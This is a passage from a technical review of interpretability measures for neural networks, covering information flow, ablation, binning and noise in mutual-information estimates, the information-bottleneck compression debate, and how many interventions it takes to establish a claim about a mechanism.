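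The paper also uses networks with random weights as a control. These untrained networks had about as many links between groups as the trained ones, and both had far more than the handcrafted networks. For one architecture, five of twelve untrained results were larger than the corresponding trained result, so the size of the structure is not evidence of learning.

This method doesn't use information flow, but both controls could test that measure. A handcrafted network would show whether the flow is high where the known computation implies it should be, and a network with random weights would show how much flow exists without learning.

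### Information gain and ablation in language models

Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, compared an information measure with an intervention in five language models from the Qwen and Gemma families. Each prompt contained a website's domain name and IP address, and the model had to copy one of them. They first used ablation and further checks to find the attention heads that mattered specifically for this task, between one and nine per model. They then ranked the neurons (single numbers in a head's output) within those heads.

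For one ranking, the researchers ablated a neuron by setting it to zero throughout the prompt, then measured the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer's first token. The other ranking used information gain and required no intervention. The researchers divided the neuron's activation at the end of the prompt into eight ranges, then measured how much knowing the range reduced uncertainty about whether the prompt was a retrieval task or an ordinary arithmetic question.

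The two rankings agreed on the most important neuron in only one of the five models. Kadir and colleagues suggest redundancy as an explanation. If several neurons carry the same signal, each can have a high information gain, but removing one has little effect because the others still carry it.

The rankings also measure different things, so the contrast between observation and intervention doesn't fully explain their disagreement. Information gain measures how much information a neuron carries about the type of prompt, while ablation measures its effect on a particular answer. A neuron that helps copy the digits of an address might matter for the answer without distinguishing the two prompt types very well.

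To measure how much information a neuron carries about the prompt, the researchers trained simple detectors on the activations. They scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a random retrieval prompt above a random prompt of another kind, so guessing gives 0.5. In the model where the rankings agreed, a detector using only that neuron scored 1.000, as did one using the whole head. In another model, a detector using the neuron with the largest ablation effect scored only 0.665, although one using the whole head scored 1.000.

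On network records from an independent source, detectors that used whole heads scored at least 0.971. Single-neuron detectors scored below 0.5 in three of the five models, so they usually ranked the two kinds of prompt in the wrong order. The information in one neuron can therefore depend heavily on the choice of prompts. With only one run per model, the study can't show how stable the neuron rankings are.

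Neither ranking is Ay and Polani's information flow, which the researchers didn't compute and which redundancy could also make small.

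## Can these measures be estimated in deterministic, high-dimensional networks?

In a network without noise, the amount of information between continuous activations is usually infinite. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measured information flow to a class label, and Kadir and colleagues sorted each neuron's activations into eight ranges. Both choices keep the amount of information finite.

### Infinite information

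Suppose X is uniform between 0 and 1 and a hidden unit T copies it. If we know the first binary digit of T, we know which half of the interval X is in, which is 1 bit of information. Every further digit adds another bit, and an exact value has infinitely many digits, so I(X;T) is infinite. It is also infinite if T = 0.001X, because we can still work out X from T.

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) explains that the mutual information between a continuous input and a hidden layer is infinite in deterministic networks with activation functions such as tanh. If the inputs come from a finite dataset, the mutual information is constant, because different inputs produce different activations for almost any weights. For example, a dataset of 4,096 equally likely inputs gives 12 bits, whatever the network has learned.

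Some networks are exceptions, because a ReLU unit can map a range of inputs to one value. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) constructs ReLU networks whose hidden layers have finite entropy, and notes that trained networks often behave similarly by mapping each class to its own point.

The measures of causal influence have the same problem. Let Y = X + Z, where X and Z are independent normal variables with variance 1. The flow from X to Y is 0.5 bits, because Z acts as noise. But if we hold Z fixed, we can recover X exactly from Y, so the imposed flow is infinite. The causal strength of the arrow from X to Y is also infinite, because Y has a single value given X and Z, but cutting the arrow spreads it over a continuous range. These two measures stay infinite if we replace X with 0.001X in the sum, so they can't rank the arrows.

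Using a finite dataset doesn't help much. Suppose we take a unit's values on N inputs, insert each one into runs on all N inputs, and get N² different outputs. We can tell from each output which value we inserted, so the flow is log₂ N bits, however small the differences between the outputs are.

### How bins and noise determine the answer

Dividing activations into bins makes the information finite, but the result depends on bin size. Suppose a layer's activations form four equally large, well-separated clusters, one per class. If each cluster has its own bin, the estimate is 2 bits. If one bin contains everything, the estimate is 0, and if each of the N data points has its own bin, it is log₂ N. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) uses a similar picture to show how these estimates depend on the geometry of the activations, and calls estimating the information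 between the input and a layer of a deterministic network "problematic, if not futile".

Adding noise has a similar effect. If a unit's activation is normal with variance 1 and we add normal noise with standard deviation β, the activation and its noisy version share

½ log₂(1 + 1/β²)

bits. This is 3.3 bits for β = 0.1 and 6.6 bits for β = 0.01. Doubling a ReLU unit's activation and halving the weights that read it leaves the network's function unchanged, but adds almost 1 bit at either noise level.

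The noise level can determine whether information appears to rise or fall during training. Goldfeld and colleagues trained a single tanh unit to separate the input 3 from the inputs −3, −1 and 1. With little noise, the four outputs first move apart, and then three of them bunch together near −1. The unit would carry 2 bits if all four outputs were fully distinguishable, and 0.81 bits after the three merged. With more noise, those three outputs are never distinguishable, so the information only rises as the two classes separate.

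Goldfeld and colleagues also trained networks with noise in the hidden layers, so that the noise was part of the network's normal operation. On handwritten digits, a deterministic network made 50 errors on average. Networks with β = 0.05 and β = 0.1 made 50 and 51, while a network with β = 0.5 made about 2,200. Researchers can therefore use performance to rule out large amounts of noise, but not to choose among small ones.

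### The dispute over compression

These problems became prominent in a dispute about how networks learn. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) tracked the mutual information between the input and each hidden layer, using 4,096 input patterns and 30 equal bins per unit. Nothing inside the network affects the input, so this quantity is also the information flow from the input to the layer. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that the layers first gained information about the correct label and then slowly lost information about the input, which they called compression.

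In *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) tested three claims of this theory: that training has these two phases, that compression causes networks to generalize well, and that the randomness of stochastic gradient descent causes compression. They concluded that none of these claims holds in general. In the updated version of the paper, they reproduced the compression with full-batch gradient descent, which removes that randomness. They also found that networks can discard information irrelevant to the task while their total information about the input rises, and that they discard it during fitting, not afterwards.

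Goldfeld and colleagues pointed out that the true mutual information in the original tanh network is constant, so the changes in the plots must come from the binning. They found that the binned value measures how tightly the activations cluster. In a noisy version of the network, information fell as inputs of the same class clustered together. When they added a penalty that kept the units from saturating, the clusters and the compression disappeared, yet test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the penalty.

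The choice of bins also affects estimates for other networks. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that fixed bins consistently showed less compression in ReLU networks than bins adapted to the activations. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), one study found no compression in ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits, while a later study found compression in VGG16, a larger image network.

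Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, avoid choosing bins by using hidden units that output only 0 or 1. A layer of ten such units has at most 1,024 states and 10 bits of entropy. They trained 375 networks on four datasets, and in most experiments a layer's information about the input ended at least 25% below its maximum. But in the examples they plotted, the maximum came in the first epoch, so the drop isn't evidence of a separate late phase.

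Compression didn't reliably improve accuracy either. The rank correlation between a layer's information and the network's accuracy ranged from −0.76 to 0.86, depending on the dataset and architecture. Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that a layer can lose information by discarding irrelevant details or by becoming uninformative about the task.

Compression occurs in some networks, but it is not a general explanation of why networks generalize. For ordinary deterministic networks, a claim about compression has to specify the bins or noise used to measure it. A claim about binned information flow also has to specify the bins, because the measured flow can change when the activations spread out, even if the network's function stays the same.

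### A class label as the output

Using a class label as the outcome avoids infinite information without adding bins or noise. If there are K classes,

I(X → Y) ≤ H(Y*) ≤ log₂ K,

where Y* is the label when we set X at random. The limit is 1 bit for two classes and 3.32 bits for ten. It holds even if X is continuous and the network is deterministic.

Estimating the flow requires only the average class probabilities for each value of X, but errors in these averages inflate the estimate. In O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' procedure, each average covers 25 images. If a factor has no influence, and the classifier is completely certain about each image but chooses each of two classes half the time, the averages will still differ by chance, giving an estimated flow of about 0.03 bits. Averaging over more images reduces this bias.

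The limit doesn't apply to causal strength, which exceeded 1 bit for the two arrows into the multiplication gate even though the output has only two values.

### How many runs each measure needs

Estimating an average causal effect requires averaging over inputs for every value we set. For Sobol indices, the standard method for independent inputs draws two separate samples of N inputs, A and B, and runs the network on both. For each of the d features, it copies that feature's values from B into A and runs the network on the result. This takes N(d + 2) runs in total. The modified sample differs from A only in that feature, so comparing the two gives the feature's total index. Comparing the modified sample with B gives the first-order index, because they share only that feature's values.

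Computing Shapley effects requires a variance share for many subsets of features, and d features have 2^d subsets. Monteiro and colleagues describe the usual remedy of sampling random orders of the features instead of going through every subset. They also report that existing methods for finding the causes of system failures from correlated inputs typically handle fewer than ten inputs.

The table compares the costs for 100 independent features and 1,000 sampled inputs:

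| Measure | Network runs |
|---|---|
| Average causal effect, two values per feature | 200,000 |
| Average causal effect, 20 values per feature | 2 million |
| First-order and total Sobol indices | 102,000 |
| Shapley effects, 100 random orders | about 10 million |
| Shapley effects, all subsets | about 10³³ |
| Information flow to a class label, 20 values per feature | 2 million |

Information flow to a label can be estimated from the same runs as the curve of average causal effects, because both use average class probabilities. With many continuous outputs, information measures need far more data, because they depend on the whole distribution of the outputs. For example, dividing the range of each of ten units into 30 bins creates about 590 trillion cells, and nearly all of them will be empty in any sample.

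Noise makes the distribution smoother, but Goldfeld and colleagues note that the number of samples needed still grows exponentially with the number of units, even when the noise level is known. For a network whose widest hidden layer had ten units, their theorem required 4 billion samples for an error of about 10% of the plotted range, though in practice their estimates stopped changing at about 4 million.

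### Why estimates level off

The simplest estimate of entropy treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. If all N samples are different, each has a frequency of 1/N, so the estimate is log₂ N however large the true entropy is. Nothnagel and Geiger showed this with 1,000 samples of independent random bits. The estimates were already too low for seven bits, and as the number of bits grew, they leveled off near log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that the usual 10,000 test images are enough for at most about ten binary units.

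Goldfeld and colleagues saw the same ceiling in their digit network. Even with only two bins per unit, the estimated entropy stayed close to the logarithm of 10,000, the number of validation images, in every layer and throughout training. Almost every image had its own combination of bins, so the estimate couldn't distinguish the layers.

Another approach is to estimate a lower bound that the mutual information almost certainly exceeds. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that such bounds can grow only logarithmically with the sample size unless we make assumptions about the distribution. If we draw N values and they all differ, the source could have infinitely many possible values or only a few times N². We can't rule out the smaller set, because draws from it would also usually all differ. A valid lower bound therefore can't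 exceed the smaller set's entropy. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) derives a limit of log N for lower bounds based on relative entropy. Under that limit, confirming 30 bits would take over a billion samples.

Some estimators are inaccurate even with abundant data. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) tested neural networks trained to estimate mutual information, using effectively unlimited samples. When the variables had passed through strongly nonlinear networks, all the estimates were too low, although the neural methods did better than a linear one.

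### Interventions outside the normal range

The estimates also depend on which values we insert. Suppose a hidden unit M is always between 5 and 6 on ordinary inputs, and the output is max(0, 4 − M). The output is then always 0, but setting M to 0 raises it to 4. We would conclude that M has a large effect, although its normal variation never changes the output. If we instead insert M's value from another ordinary input, M stays between 5 and 6, and we correctly find no effect on ordinary inputs.

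Resampling one unit at a time can still create combinations of values that never otherwise occur, like the mismatched copies in the diamond network, so the method requires an assumption about which units can vary independently.

Asiaee shows that the strength of an intervention can greatly affect the result. In one experiment, a compressed digit classifier kept 256 of the 512 units in a hidden layer. The test swapped activations between images in both the original and compressed networks, then checked whether their predictions still agreed. They agreed 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Every inserted value came from a real image, but the stronger swaps mixed activations from two images in roughly equal parts. These unusual combinations of activations may explain the drop, although stronger swaps would also expose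 more of the ordinary differences between the networks.

A generative model like the one O'Shaughnessy and colleagues trained avoids unrealistic activations by changing the input instead, but this assumes that the generator is accurate and that its factors are independent. A poor generator can also hide an effect almost entirely, as happened in one of Goyal and colleagues' tests.

### Guarantees that allow early stopping

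Even with a well-chosen intervention, an ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if we fix the number of runs in advance. If we keep checking the interval and stop as soon as the result looks good, it will miss the true value more than 5% of the time.

Asiaee solves this with confidence sequences, which provide a new interval after every run. With 95% probability, all the intervals contain the true average, so we can stop at any time. To construct them, we imagine a gambler for each possible value of the average, who bets against that value. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler's money has at most a 5% chance of ever growing 20-fold. We can therefore rule out a value once the money bet against it has grown that much.

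The gambling method adapts to how much the scores vary, so in Asiaee's experiments it needed 10 to 30 times fewer interventions than a simpler method that uses only their range. In GPT-2 small, restoring 13 heads from the indirect object identification circuit recovered an estimated 97% of the normal score. The gambling method needed 102 interventions to confirm a recovery of at least 90%, while the simpler method needed 1,875.

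These guarantees apply to averages of scores between 0 and 1, such as an average class probability under an intervention. They don't cover information flow, which is a nonlinear function of such averages. Asiaee limits each recovery score to this range, partly because extreme values may come from unrealistic interventions. But this also counts a harmful patch as zero, which changes the quantity being measured. If we choose the best of many components, we also need a stricter error level for each one.

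For discrete variables, *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) shows how to compute a confidence interval for the mutual information from a sample size fixed in advance. With ten values of the cause and ten classes, about 14,500 samples are enough to limit the total absolute error in the estimated joint probabilities to 0.1 with 95% confidence. The interval is then computed from these estimates and their error bound.

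### What experiments can establish about a mechanism

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, ask how many experiments it takes to establish a claim about how a network computes. Their answer depends on D*, the average information per experiment that separates the actual mechanism from the closest one for which the claim would be false. If D* is zero, no number of experiments can establish the claim. Otherwise, at error level α, any method that is sure to confirm it eventually needs an average of at least

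log(1/α) / D*

experiments, using natural logarithms.

Suppose we claim that patching a set of heads produces the expected answer more than 90% of the time. If the true rate is 95%, D* is the relative entropy between success rates of 95% and 90%, or 0.0167. At an error level of 5%, we need at least 180 interventions on average. If the true rate is 91%, we need about 5,200, because the number required grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance between the true rate and the 90% threshold.

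Sometimes D* is zero because the experiments don't reach the relevant part of the system. He and colleagues construct a recurrent network and a feedforward chain that have the same input-output relationship at a particular delay. Experiments that only set the input and read the output at that delay can't tell them apart. Recording a single internal unit is expected to give odds of 20 to 1 between the two in about 17 trials.

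Trained networks with the same accuracy can also differ internally. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks that all solved a task perfectly. For each network, they looked for the smallest set of hidden units whose values, when copied from another run, produced that run's answer more than 90% of the time. This set contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

Simply measuring each set's success rate on a batch of prompts can give false results, because the best of many sets may have scored well by luck. In six GPT-2 models, He and colleagues tested claims that were false by half a percentage point. Simple measurement accepted them 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000. Their sequential test accepted none in 3,600 trials.

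They then tested 223 claims about attention heads in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Each claim was that some set of at most a given number of heads was enough to carry the answer at a given success rate. They confirmed 220 of the claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. They had also predicted a range for the number of interventions each claim would need, and 89% of the actual numbers fell within the predicted range.

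Showing that no smaller set is enough takes more interventions, because the experiment has to rule out every smaller set. Testing all the heads in a model individually took about 1,000 interventions, and testing all the pairs took 100,000 to 300,000. In 6 of the 16 combinations of model and task, He and colleagues could determine the exact size of the smallest set. For recalling capital cities, the smallest set had two heads in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but three in related models with 0.5 billion and 3 billion.
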